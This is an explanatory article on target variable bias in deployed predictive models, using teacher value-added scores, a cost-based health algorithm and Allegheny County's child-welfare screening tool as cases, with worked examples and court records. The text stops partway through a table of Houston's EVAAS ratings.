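# Target variable bias in deployed predictive models: teacher dismissals, medical resources and child-welfare screening

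## What a model is trained to predict, and the three systems

Target variable bias is a systematic difference between the outcome that decision-makers care about and the recorded quantity that a predictive model learns to predict in its place. Schools, health systems and public agencies use predictive models to help decide which teachers to keep, which patients to offer extra care and which families to investigate. Databases don't directly record good teaching, illness or harm to children, so developers use test scores, medical bills and foster-care placements instead. This substitution may do little damage or a great deal. Three American systems have been scrutinized enough to show its effects in practice: value-added scores for teachers, a commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra care, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which scores reports of suspected child maltreatment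 in the county around Pittsburgh.

### Fitting a model to past cases

Developers build a predictive model from past cases. Each case has features (X), which are facts available at the time of the decision, such as a patient's age and earlier diagnoses, and a label (Y), which is the fact the developers want to predict. A fitting procedure searches for the formula that uses the features to make the closest guesses at the labels. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the formula multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Newer methods allow more complicated formulas but have the same aim. For a new person, whose label is unknown, the formula produces a score that estimates E[Y | X], the average label among people with features X.

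To test a formula, the builders set some past cases aside, fit the formula to the rest, and compare its guesses for the reserved cases with their labels. When researchers rebuilt the Allegheny tool in 2017, they fitted candidate models to 32,086 records and tested them on another 14,417, according to *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018). Such a test guards against a formula that reproduces old cases but fails on new ones, though not against bad labels, because the reserved cases carry labels from the same source. If the same process has mislabelled both sets of cases in the same way, the performance figures look fine and nobody can tell from them where the model errs, as Passi and Barocas point out in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019).

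Criminal justice offers a clean illustration. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, and the records show only whom the police arrested again. Suppose that in each of two groups, A and B, 40 of every 100 people released from jail reoffend, and that the police arrest 30 of the 40 in group A but only 20 of the 40 in group B. A flawless model of re-arrest puts the risk at 30 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B. The reserved cases confirm both figures exactly, although the risk of reoffending is the same in both groups. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, write the general relation, leaving false arrests aside, as

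E[Y | X] = (1 − γ) · E[Y* | X]

where Y* is reoffending, Y is re-arrest, and γ is the share of reoffenders whom the police do not arrest (0.25 in group A, 0.5 in group B). The arrest data alone do not reveal γ. That takes an assumption or information from outside, such as the surveys that Fogliato and colleagues cite, which suggest that white Americans use or sell drugs at least as often as Black Americans, who are more than twice as likely to face arrest for it.

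In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) therefore divide model-building into a measurement step, in which the builders choose a recorded quantity (Y) to represent the thing they care about (Y*), and a prediction step, in which they fit a formula to that quantity. Accuracy on reserved cases measures the success of the prediction step only. Builders who never think about measurement implicitly assume that Y and Y* are the same. If they are right, accuracy is very informative, but the evidence for that assumption has to come from elsewhere.

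### Terms

The *intended outcome*, Y*, is what decision-makers care about and usually cannot observe directly, such as whether a patient is seriously ill. The *label*, Y, is the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict, such as the cost of the patient's care. A label is a *proxy* when it stands in for a different kind of outcome, as cost does for illness. A mistaken diagnosis code is also a faulty label, but it is not a proxy in this sense because it is still a record of illness. Usage varies in the literature, with Guerdan and colleagues calling Y* the "target variable" and Fogliato and colleagues using the same term for recorded re-arrest.

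Social scientists have long had to measure things that can't be observed directly, which they call constructs. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought two of their tests for such measures to computer science. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the intended concept. Income, for instance, is a poor measure of social position for a wealthy artist who earns little. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is a matter of degree and that arguments for it draw on several kinds of evidence. *Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. They illustrate unreliability with Tim Clifford, a New York City middle-school teacher with over 26 years' experience, whose value-added score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A real change could in principle produce such a jump, but it is unlikely in such an experienced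 teacher. A measure can also be perfectly reliable and still invalid. A hospital bill, for example, comes to the same total every time it is added up, even when it is a poor measure of how ill the patient is.

*Calibration* means that people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. If 30 of every 100 white children with a given risk score later enter foster care, so should 30 of every 100 Black children with that score. Chouldechova and colleagues state the condition as P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = P(Y = 1 | S = s) for every group g, where S is the score and Y is the label. Suppose the police's arrest rates in the earlier example hold throughout each group, and one person from A and one from B both have risk scores of 30 per cent. Both have a 30 per cent chance of re-arrest, so the model is calibrated for re-arrest, but their chances of reoffending are 0.30 ÷ 0.75 =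 40 per cent in group A and 0.30 ÷ 0.5 = 60 per cent in group B.

### The three systems

Value-added models score teachers using their pupils' present and past test scores, usually with administrative facts such as race, gender, eligibility for free or cheaper school lunches, first language and special-education status. The label is the pupil's test score, and the intended outcome is good teaching. *Value-Added Modeling*, a review of the field by Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), explains that most of the research concerns mathematics and reading in grades 4 to 8 because American schools test pupils in these subjects every year from grade 3 to grade 8. A teacher's value-added score becomes part of their evaluation, and some districts, including Houston, which has its own rating scale, let it count towards dismissal. One widely used product is the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS),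 made by the software company SAS.

The health algorithm scores patients, and health systems buy it to choose whom to enrol in a care management programme. The programme gives people with complex health needs extra nursing, appointments and coordination. The intended outcome is the benefit that a patient would draw from it. According to Jacobs and Wallach, designers of such models assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and that these are the patients whose care will cost most. They therefore use future cost as the label. The model predicts it from records of past care, and a patient whose score passes a threshold becomes a candidate for the programme. Cost can understate need when people lack access to care, because someone who is ill but seldom sees a doctor has low costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues,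 found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

The AFST scores children when someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to Allegheny County. A call screener decides whether to screen the report in, that is, send it for investigation, often without anyone having met the family. Since August 2016 the screener has also seen the AFST score, which runs from 1 to 20. Each score covers a twentieth of the cases, ranked by estimated risk, so two children who both score 19 may differ more in risk than one who scores 6 and one who scores 10. The score is based on county records about everyone connected with the report: earlier referrals, public welfare, jail, juvenile probation, mental health and drug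 treatment. The developers had more than 800 such variables and used 71 in the first of the tool's several versions. They did not use the content of the allegation, so a child can score low even when the caller describes an emergency.

The tool is intended to predict severe maltreatment, but its label is placement in foster care within two years of a report that the county screened in. Chouldechova and colleagues, who worked on the tool, give two reasons for using placement. The first is that it is directly observable and, in their view, a good proxy for severe maltreatment. The second is that call screeners do not decide on placement. If the model predicted something the screeners controlled, a high score might lead them to bring it about, and the model would seem accurate because it had influenced them. Both reasons are sensible, but the second concerns who controls the label, not whether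 the label tracks harm. Allegheny County's public description, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm within two years", although the model predicts placement. The two can differ, because a child can suffer harm that no investigator finds, and a court can order a removal that later looks mistaken.

### Scoring a teacher by the gap

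The health algorithm and the AFST predict something about the person they score. A value-added model scores a teacher, but it predicts each pupil's test score and then attributes the difference between the actual and predicted scores to the teacher.

Take a teacher with four pupils. Suppose the district has worked out, from all its pupils, that the best guess at this year's score is 20 plus 0.7 times last year's score. (Koedel and colleagues put the usual weight on the earlier score between 0.6 and 0.8. Real models bring in the other facts about pupils as well.)

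| Pupil | Last year's score | Predicted score | Actual score | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 40 | 48 | 54 | +6 |
| Ben | 50 | 55 | 56 | +1 |
| Cara | 60 | 62 | 59 | −3 |
| Dev | 80 | 76 | 84 | +8 |

The gaps add up to 12, so the teacher's value-added is 12 ÷ 4 = 3 points. If Dev had a cold on the day of the test and scored 72, Dev's gap would be −4 and the sum would be zero. The teacher would then be rated exactly average, despite having taught the same lessons.

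Estimates based on small classes vary a lot by chance, so analysts commonly shrink each one towards the average teacher. They multiply the teacher's gap from the average by V ÷ (V + E), where V is the variance of true teacher effects and E is the error variance of this teacher's estimate. Suppose V is 4 and the chance variation in a single pupil's score has a variance of 48. With four pupils, E is 48 ÷ 4 = 12, the multiplier is 4 ÷ 16, and a 3-point gap shrinks to 0.75. With 24 pupils, E is 2 and the same gap shrinks only to 2. Shrinkage makes the scores more stable, but it also pulls the scores of unusual teachers towards the average.

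Koedel and colleagues call this version the two-step or "average residuals" model. EVAAS is more elaborate and also tracks what pupils' earlier teachers contributed, but it too treats each teacher as average until the test scores show otherwise.

In the other two systems, a prediction error is a fault that the actual bill or placement eventually reveals. A value-added score is itself the average of the prediction errors for a teacher's class, and there is no later event to check it against. The score includes the effect of anything that moved the pupils' results but is missing from the formula. If parents hire a tutor because the teacher is weak, the teacher's score goes up. Value-added scores can therefore be wrong because tests may miss much of what good teaching is, or because the gap between predicted and actual results may not be the teacher's doing. Koedel and colleagues agree that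 schools do not assign pupils to teachers at random, but they regard how far the usual controls make up for that as an empirical question.

### Where the term comes from

Concern about this problem predates the phrase "target variable bias". Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, examined it as a problem for American employment law. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), a joint statement to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, they explained that an employer who wants software to find "good" employees must first define "good" in measurable terms. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and each one can affect protected groups differently. Passi and Barocas later spent six months observing a corporate data science team and found that its members negotiated what to predict, seldom making ethical considerations explicit. Jacobs and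 Wallach used both value-added scores and cost-based health algorithms as worked examples. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call much the same problem "target-construct mismatch". Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, still trace many failures of predictive models to how practitioners formulate the problem when the target is an abstract concept.

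Guerdan and colleagues credit the phrase "target variable bias" to two earlier papers, the older of which is about the AFST. In that paper, Chouldechova and colleagues propose an "oracle test", which asks what concerns would remain if an oracle could predict with perfect accuracy which children will enter foster care. Under the heading "Target variable bias", they note that placement may be only a proxy for severe maltreatment or neglect. Racial differences in reporting, screening and investigation may also make it a closer match for some groups than for others. Fogliato and colleagues narrowed the phrase to such differences between groups. Guerdan and colleagues widened it to cover any systematic difference between the intended outcome and its recorded proxy, and they list five sources, including measurement error and confounding. The wider definition has the advantage of including labels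 that are equally inaccurate for every group.

Guerdan and colleagues also discuss all three cases, writing that models with target variable bias have contributed to the "unwarranted firing of teachers", kept access to medical care unequal, and worried social workers who investigate reports of child abuse and neglect. These claims differ greatly in strength, since concern among staff is far from proof of harm. The evidence cited for them is also uneven. The medical claim rests on the audit by Obermeyer and colleagues, and the child-welfare claim on research with the workers themselves. For the firings, they cite a 2016 paper by Aaron Chalfin and colleagues on selecting workers with machine learning, which their own appendix lists under hiring. A paper on selection cannot establish that anyone was dismissed without good reason, so evidence of that has to come from other records.

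| System | Evidence on the score itself | Evidence on its use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value-added scores | Experiments that assign pupils to teachers at random; statistical tests of bias and stability | Court records; press reports on dismissed teachers; studies of evaluation policies |
| Health algorithm | Audit that compares scores with patients' health; the manufacturer's check on national data; trials of other labels | Enrolment rules and records |
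| AFST | Studies of referral and placement records | Interviews with workers and observation of their work; process evaluation (2018) and impact evaluation (2019) for the county |

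## How a proxy distorts predictions: the theory

Incomplete arrest records are one way a label can differ from the intended outcome. Guerdan and colleagues name five sources of target variable bias: outcome measurement error, intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding. Measurement error can affect any label. The other four arise when the decision a model informs also changes the outcome the model predicts. For example, an investigation may change what happens to a child.

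### Errors in the record

A yes-or-no label can be wrong in two ways: the records can show an event that never happened, or miss one that did. Within a group g, let a be the false-positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the records list as having it. Let b be the false-negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the records miss. For a person with features x, a model that predicts the label perfectly will then give the probability

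P(Y = 1 | x, g) = a + (1 − a − b) · P(Y* = 1 | x, g)

If p is the true probability, a fraction p of such people have the outcome, and the records show it for a fraction 1 − b of them. The remaining 1 − p do not have it, but the records wrongly show it for a fraction a of them. The total fraction recorded as having the outcome is (1 − b)p + a(1 − p), which rearranges to the right-hand side. Setting a to zero gives the earlier equation for re-arrest.

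Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) discuss the example of diabetes at length in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*. Surveys record whether a person has a diagnosis, and diabetics with poor access to health care are less likely to have one. Suppose that 5 per cent of people without diabetes have a mistaken diagnosis, and that doctors miss 30 per cent of insured diabetics and 50 per cent of uninsured ones. A model trained on these diagnoses would give an insured person whose true risk is 60 per cent a score of 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.60 = 44 per cent. An uninsured person with the same true risk would get 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 32 per cent, about the same as an insured person whose true risk is 42 per cent. A clinic that offers further tests to people with the highest scores will tend to pass over the uninsured.

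If a and b were the same for everybody, the scores would be too low for high risks and too high for very low risks, but a person with a higher true risk would still always have a higher score. That is acceptable if an agency only ranks people, but not if it acts whenever the predicted risk passes 50 per cent.

The order stays the same as long as a + b is less than 1, a condition that *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) includes in its version of the formula. That version also lets the error rates depend on the decision, which is sensible because investigators who visit a family are more likely to discover maltreatment than officials who never visit. However, it assumes that the rates do not vary with the person's features, so a single value of b for each group is too crude if doctors overlook diabetes mainly in younger patients.

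Costs and test scores can take many values, and purely random error does less harm there. Write the label as Y = Y* + e, where e is the error. Then

E[Y | x] = E[Y* | x] + E[e | x]

If the errors average zero at every value of x, the last term is zero and the predictions are right on average. One pupil has a headache on the day of the test and another guesses luckily, but over many pupils these effects cancel. The only harm is that the builders need more data to reach the same precision. If the errors are correlated with the features or the group, they no longer cancel, and their average becomes part of the prediction. Mikhaeil and colleagues prove for linear regression that the prediction errors then vary systematically with the features too. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove these errors, but it does make the builders more confident in the predictions.

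Random error in a yes-or-no label can bias estimates of risk, because a true "no" can only be misrecorded as a "yes". If clerks flip one record in ten at random, people with a true risk of 5 per cent appear to have a risk of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14 per cent.

### An accurate cost model that picks the wrong patients

Suppose that groups A and B each contain 100 people with 1 illness, 100 with 2, and so on up to 10. Spending per illness is $2,000 a year in group A and $1,500 in group B, where people find it harder to see a doctor. A model predicts everyone's cost exactly, and a care management programme admits everyone whose predicted cost is at least $12,000. Reaching that figure takes 6 illnesses in group A and 8 in group B, so the programme admits 500 people from group A and only 300 from group B. If it gave the same 800 places to the people with the most illnesses, it would admit everyone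 with 7 or more, 400 from each group.

| Illnesses | Cost in group A | Cost in group B | Who gets in, by cost | Who gets in, by illness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | $12,000 | $9,000 | A only | Nobody |
| 7 | $14,000 | $10,500 | A only | A and B |
| 8 | $16,000 | $12,000 | A and B | A and B |

Under the cost rule, 100 places go to people in A with 6 illnesses rather than people in B with 7. Yet the model is perfectly calibrated on cost, since people with a score of $12,000 cost $12,000 in both groups. At that score, people in A have 6 illnesses and people in B have 8. Obermeyer and colleagues found this kind of gap in real patients' records.

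Suppose the model is instead given only the number of illnesses each person has, not their group or past bills. It then predicts the overall average of $1,750 per illness. That is too low for everyone in A and too high for everyone in B, so the model is no longer calibrated on cost. But it leads to better decisions. The predicted cost is now $10,500 for 6 illnesses and $12,250 for 7, so the same $12,000 cut-off admits 400 people from each group.

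*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) works out when this happens in general. For example, two people may have identical arrest records although one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little influence on behaviour, that person probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Adding the neighbourhood to a model correctly raises that person's predicted risk of re-arrest, even though they are less likely to reoffend than the other.

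The general rule is to leave out a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, it is correlated with the label but is either uncorrelated with the intended outcome or correlated with it in the opposite direction. Group membership in the spending example was correlated with the label alone. Builders can check the correlation with the label in their data, but they have to make an assumption about the correlation with the intended outcome. The common practice of giving a model every available feature therefore relies on the quality of the label. This practice is reasonable when the label differs from the intended outcome only by independent noise, since Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra information generally helps in that case.

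### When the decision changes the outcome

The patients' costs and illnesses in this example are fixed, but many decisions change the outcomes they are supposed to respond to. The other four sources of bias are a concern only when the outcome depends on what the decision-maker does. A stranger's guess at the price of a house does not change what it sold for, so old sales provide the right answer for every house. An investigation, however, can change what happens to a child. Each child therefore has two possible outcomes, Y*(1) if the county investigates and Y*(0) if it does not, and only one of them happens. Intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding all make it difficult to learn about the outcome that did not happen.

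*Intervention effects* occur when past decisions have altered the outcomes in the data. Suppose that a county has investigated 100 families of type P and 100 of type Q, and that without help 40 children of each type would have come to harm. The services that follow an investigation reduce this to 10 for type P and make no difference for type Q. A model fitted to these records estimates the risk at 10 per cent for P and 40 per cent for Q. Call screeners who trust the scores will stop investigating type P, the families whom investigation helps. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, warn that child-welfare models can fail in this way. A decision can even move the label and the intended outcome in opposite directions. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a medical programme that raises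 a patient's costs while improving the patient's health.

Which of the two outcomes a model should predict depends on what the decision-maker offers. An agency that offers help, such as tutoring, needs to know what will happen to people who do not get it. A bank needs to know what will happen if it approves a loan. Guerdan and colleagues call the first problem "selective intervention" and the second "selective opportunity". The AFST's developers had selective intervention in mind, since they wanted to assess the risk to a child before the county steps in.

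*Selective labels* occur when the data contain outcomes only for people who received a particular decision. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Allegheny County sees whether a reported child enters foster care only if it screens in that report or a later one. This makes models hard to build and to test. As D’Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the evaluation data come from "the very decision system we seek to improve". The resulting errors can be large enough to matter. Coston and colleagues cite consumer-lending research in which disparities between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants.

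*Selection bias* arises when past decisions depended on the characteristics of each case, so that the cases with known outcomes are not a fair sample. Suppose that screeners investigated 90 per cent of reports about families with earlier referrals and 10 per cent of the others. Families without referrals will then be underrepresented among the labelled cases. Analysts who know this can correct the imbalance by giving those families more weight, provided that screeners investigated at least some of them. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that any non-random data collection can cause selection bias, even if no decision changes the outcomes. The bias does more damage when decisions do change outcomes, because the same decisions also determine which outcomes can be observed.

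*Confounding* is harder to repair. It arises when something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. Suppose 200 reports have identical features, but in half of them the caller describes something alarming. Screeners investigate those 100, and 30 of the children enter foster care. If they had also investigated the other 100, 5 more children would have entered care. The recorded risk for such reports is 30 per cent, although the true average is 35 ÷ 200 = 17.5 per cent. Reweighting cannot correct this, because all 200 reports look the same in the data. The AFST is exposed to this problem because screeners hear the allegation and the model does not use it. In a task where the decision does not affect the outcome, such private knowledge would be an advantage, because the person could supply information the model lacked.

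Researchers who study how people work with predictive models have mostly ignored these complications. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments and found that in 66 of them the researchers treated the label as the intended outcome, gave the person and the model the same information, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes.

### The right kind of label under the wrong conditions

Tal (2023) argues in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that developers need to do more than choose the right kind of label, such as illness instead of cost. Decision-makers usually want to know what would happen under conditions that never held when the data were collected, and no record of actual events can measure that directly. Tal calls the resulting mismatch between what they want to predict and what the data measure target specification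 bias.

Tal's main example is a 1995 project in which a team including the computer scientist Rich Caruana built models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was death, and there is no reason to think the deaths were miscounted. Caruana's neural network predicted them well. A second model, which produced readable rules from the same data, included the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This was probably because doctors knew asthmatics were in danger and treated them more aggressively, often in intensive care, so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the predictions to choose whom to admit would have sent home the patients who most needed a bed. The doctors wanted to know each patient's risk of death if everyone received the same care, but the records showed the risk under the care each patient actually received.

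Guerdan and colleagues would call this an intervention effect, and their idea overlaps a good deal with Tal's. Tal's version makes clear which remedies will fail. A better label solves the problem when cost is used to stand in for illness, but death was already the right kind of label for the pneumonia patients. More data from the same hospital would contain the same pattern of treatment. A fairness rule that equalizes some error rate between groups would rely on the same misleading data about deaths. Correcting the predictions requires someone to know, or find out, how doctors treat asthmatics.

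Tal compares the situation to timekeeping. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom that nothing disturbs, and no laboratory has such an atom. Physicists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from this ideal and include the difference in the clock's error. The comparison is helpful, but it makes medicine look a little more settled than it is. Physicists agree on what an undisturbed atom is, while doctors, patients and insurers may disagree about which conditions to hold equal. Tal accepts this, and notes that it would make little sense to allocate care to children with asthma according to the diagnosis they would have received as adults.

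### Goals that the label leaves out

A model can also perfectly predict one outcome that matters to a decision but ignore the others. This is *omitted payoff bias*, which Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) examined in their work on judges' bail decisions. Coston and colleagues apply it to call screeners, who may want to prevent both immediate danger and long-term neglect. Suppose that one child has a 30 per cent risk of immediate danger and a 10 per cent risk of long-term neglect, and another has risks of 20 and 50 per cent. A model of immediate danger ranks the first child higher, but a screener who considers the two harms equally serious would start with the second. Even if the model predicts immediate danger accurately, testing it only on that outcome will overstate how useful it is to the screener.

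A proxy may also omit the effect of the decision itself. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points out that when an expert's decision is a form of intervention, working out its full payoff requires knowing what the intervention achieves. The same problem arises in the care management programme, where cost stands in for illness and illness in turn stands in for benefit. Replacing cost with a perfect measure of illness would remove only the first substitution. One patient might have a 50 per cent chance of an emergency admission without the programme and a 45 per cent chance with it, while another's chance might fall from 30 to 10 per cent. The second patient would gain four times as much from the programme despite being at lower risk without it.

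Recent work has made this distinction central. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, separate three quantities that a risk score might estimate:

- E[Y | X], the average outcome in past data, whatever anyone did at the time
- E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome if nobody intervenes, or baseline risk
- E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the average difference that the intervention makes

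They find that developers most often use the simple average of past outcomes. This is also the most fragile choice, because it changes whenever the mix of past interventions changes. A model built during a pilot scheme may be wrong once the scheme ends.

Prediction alone is sometimes enough to make a decision. Liu and colleagues borrow an example from Kleinberg and colleagues (2015), in which a person decides whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast is enough to decide, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather and everyone knows what it does in the rain. A doctor considering a drug, by contrast, doesn't know what it will do for this patient. Social programmes fall somewhere between. In Los Angeles County, researchers predict who is about to become homeless so that outreach workers can offer them cash. If the cash works for nearly everyone, predicting who is at risk is enough to decide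 who should be offered it.

An American programme scored unemployed claimants from 1 to 20 on how long they were likely to need benefits and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. The predictions were better than those of earlier models in other states, but a 2003 evaluation that Liu and colleagues discuss found that they were generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

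Agencies may still be justified in ranking people by risk instead of expected benefit. Liu and colleagues note that there can be strong moral reasons to help the worst off first, even if others would gain more, and that the effects of an intervention are much harder to estimate than baseline risk. They ask agencies that rank by risk to defend the choice on those grounds rather than assume that the people at highest risk would benefit most.

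### Testing a label without seeing the intended outcome

There are indirect ways to test a label, each of which depends on assumptions of its own.

The most common way to check a label is to compare it with other outcomes. Analysts fit a model to the label, then test whether its scores also track other quantities that should be related to the intended outcome. A child-welfare agency might compare a model of foster-care placement with hospital records, new referrals and confirmed allegations. The scores should also not track things that are conceptually distinct from the intended outcome. Agreement between measures is evidence for the label, but Coston and colleagues caution that the second measure may share the faults of the first. Re-arrests and convictions, for example, both depend on whom the police stop. A high overall correlation can also hide differences between groups. In the spending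 example, the correlation between cost and number of illnesses is 0.96, and the problem appears only when analysts compare people with the same score in the two groups.

Sensitivity analysis calculates how large unknown error rates would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues developed this approach for claims about fairness. In the re-arrest example, the recorded rates of 30 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B suggest that A is the riskier group. If the true rate in A is 40 per cent, that conclusion holds only if the police miss fewer than half of the reoffenders in B, because 0.20 ÷ 0.5 is also 40 per cent. If outside evidence suggests that a miss rate of one half is plausible, the data cannot establish which group is riskier. Guerdan and colleagues also want methods that vary several sources of bias at once, since real systems seldom have only one.

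When researchers simulate data, they invent the intended outcome and so know it exactly. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took the records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county and generated fictional future offences from each person's age, past arrests and neighbourhood. They then varied how strongly neighbourhood affected offending, and compared models with and without neighbourhood as a feature. The assumed strength of that effect determined which model predicted the fictional offences better. Such a study can show that a method fails under certain conditions, or that a choice of features is safe under a wide range of them, but not which conditions hold in the county. Guerdan and colleagues add that researchers often design simulations around the problem their method addresses, which can make the method look more reliable than it would be in practice.

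Whether to rely on any of these depends partly on why the intended outcome is missing. Liu and colleagues distinguish outcomes that nobody can observe, such as all the crimes a person commits, from outcomes that someone could measure but hasn't, such as a patient's health needs. For the second kind, the best test may be to collect the data. That costs money, and in child welfare or criminal justice it can also mean more surveillance of the people the model scores.

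## Court records and press reports on dismissed teachers

A faulty label does not harm a teacher until a district acts on it. Guerdan and colleagues write that value-added scores led to the "unwarranted firing of teachers". Showing this requires evidence that districts dismissed teachers because of their scores and that those teachers were good enough to keep. Court files and newspapers contain a lot about the dismissals but much less about how well the teachers taught.

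### A simulation cited for real dismissals

Guerdan and colleagues support their claim with a simulation from *Productivity and Selection of Human Capital with Machine Learning* (Chalfin, Danieli and colleagues, 2016). The paper estimated what pupils would gain if districts used predictions to decide which teachers to keep after a probationary period. Its data covered 664 mathematics teachers and 707 English teachers in grades 4 to 8. Chalfin and colleagues predicted each teacher's value-added in 2011 from two years of test scores, classroom observations and surveys. The simulation then removed the 10% of teachers with the lowest predictions and put average teachers in their place.

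The average pupil's score rose by 0.0167 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.0111 in English. These averages include the 90% of pupils who kept their teacher, and the gain for the other 10% was ten times the average. Removing the 10% of teachers whom principals rated lowest would have achieved roughly half as much. Chalfin and colleagues argue that the results support using such predictions. By their rough estimate, doing so could be two or three times as cost-effective as cutting class sizes by a third in the first years of elementary school.

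No school dismissed anyone in this study. The simulation also could not have revealed a good teacher with a misleading score, because Chalfin and colleagues assume that schools grant tenure to raise test scores. They discuss omitted payoff bias but consider it harmless here if one accepts test scores as the key measure, or if teaching creativity and critical thinking goes along with teaching the tested material. The study covers hiring only for police officers in Philadelphia, so the appendix by Guerdan and colleagues is also wrong to list the study under educator hiring.

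*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, by the same four researchers, makes the same claim about teachers and cites a more suitable source, a 2012 Washington Post article by Bill Turque about a teacher who lost her job in Washington, DC.

### Sarah Wysocki and the IMPACT system

The District of Columbia Public Schools dismissed the teacher Sarah Wysocki in 2011 under IMPACT, an evaluation system it had introduced in 2009. The National Research Council's *An Evaluation of the Public Schools of the District of Columbia* (2015) describes how the system worked. In 2010–11, a teacher's own value-added score made up 50 per cent of the total score, classroom observations 35 per cent, the teacher's contribution to the school community 10 per cent, and the whole school's value-added score 5 per cent. Principals' assessments of attendance and professional conduct could only lower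 the total. The district could dismiss a teacher after a single rating of "ineffective", or after two consecutive years as "minimally effective".

These weights applied only to teachers of reading and mathematics in grades 4 to 8, who made up less than a fifth of the district's teachers, according to Education Next (2022). For other teachers, observations counted for 75 per cent.

A very low value-added score is hard to outweigh when it counts for half of the total. Suppose the district marks every part from 1 to 4, and a teacher gets 1 for value-added and 3.5 for everything else. The total is 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.25, which is lower than the total for a colleague who gets 2.5 on every part. In 2012–13 the district cut the weight of value-added to 35 per cent. With that weight, the teacher's total would have been 0.65 × 3.5 + 0.35 × 1 = 2.63, which is higher than the colleague's.

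Loewus (2012), summarizing Turque's article in *When Value-Added Scores Don't Make Sense*, writes that Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, had excellent observation ratings and praise from colleagues and parents, but that a low value-added score "trumped her positives in the classroom". More than half of her pupils had come from another elementary school, which was under investigation because its test papers had an unusually high number of erasures, a possible sign that adults had corrected the answers. Wysocki said that some pupils who had scored "advanced" the year before arrived with no reading skills. Loewus had reported in July 2011 that the district was calculating value-added with scores from 100 schools still under investigation for cheating.

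Inflated scores from earlier years, which the model uses as a feature, lower the next teacher's value-added even if the label, this year's test scores, is accurate. In the example with Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev, each extra point on last year's score raised the prediction by 0.7. If somebody had added 10 points to last year's scores for half of the class, the predictions for those pupils would be 7 points too high, and the teacher's value-added would be 3.5 points too low. The teacher would then score half a point below average instead of 3 points above.

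Wysocki appealed and lost. Jason Kamras, the official who created IMPACT, said that such a large gap between observations and value-added was "quite rare" and "doesn't necessarily suggest that anything wrong happened". His point has some merit, since a teacher can impress observers without raising test scores. The investigation of the other school was still open in March 2012. The press reports therefore plausibly explain how Wysocki's score could have been wrong, but they don't establish that it was.

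### Errors in 44 scores

In another case, the district itself admitted that Mathematica Policy Research, the company that calculated its value-added scores, had made errors for 44 of the 440 teachers with scores in 2012–13 (Ujifusa, 2014, *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in ‘Value Added’ Scores*). Half of the 44 received ratings that were too low, and the other half received ratings that were too high. The district had dismissed one teacher because of the errors and said it was trying to reinstate that person.

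This is the clearest mistaken dismissal on record in Washington or Houston, because the employer accepted that it had relied on a wrong score. However, it is weak evidence of target variable bias, because the error came from Mathematica's failure to carry out its own method correctly. The other 396 scores could be free of such errors and still measure teaching poorly.

### How Houston rated its teachers

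The record for Houston is much fuller. Its school district used EVAAS scores in teacher evaluations from 2011 to 2015, and pupils' test results counted for half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, sued the district in 2014. The main document is Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith's 2017 opinion in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas.

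EVAAS compared the average growth of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. To produce a rating, the system divided the result by its standard error, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance:

Teacher Gain Index = EVAAS score ÷ standard error

| Index | Rating | Stated meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 or more | Well above | Pupils substantially exceeded expected growth |
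| 1 to just under 2 | Above | Pupils exceeded average growth |
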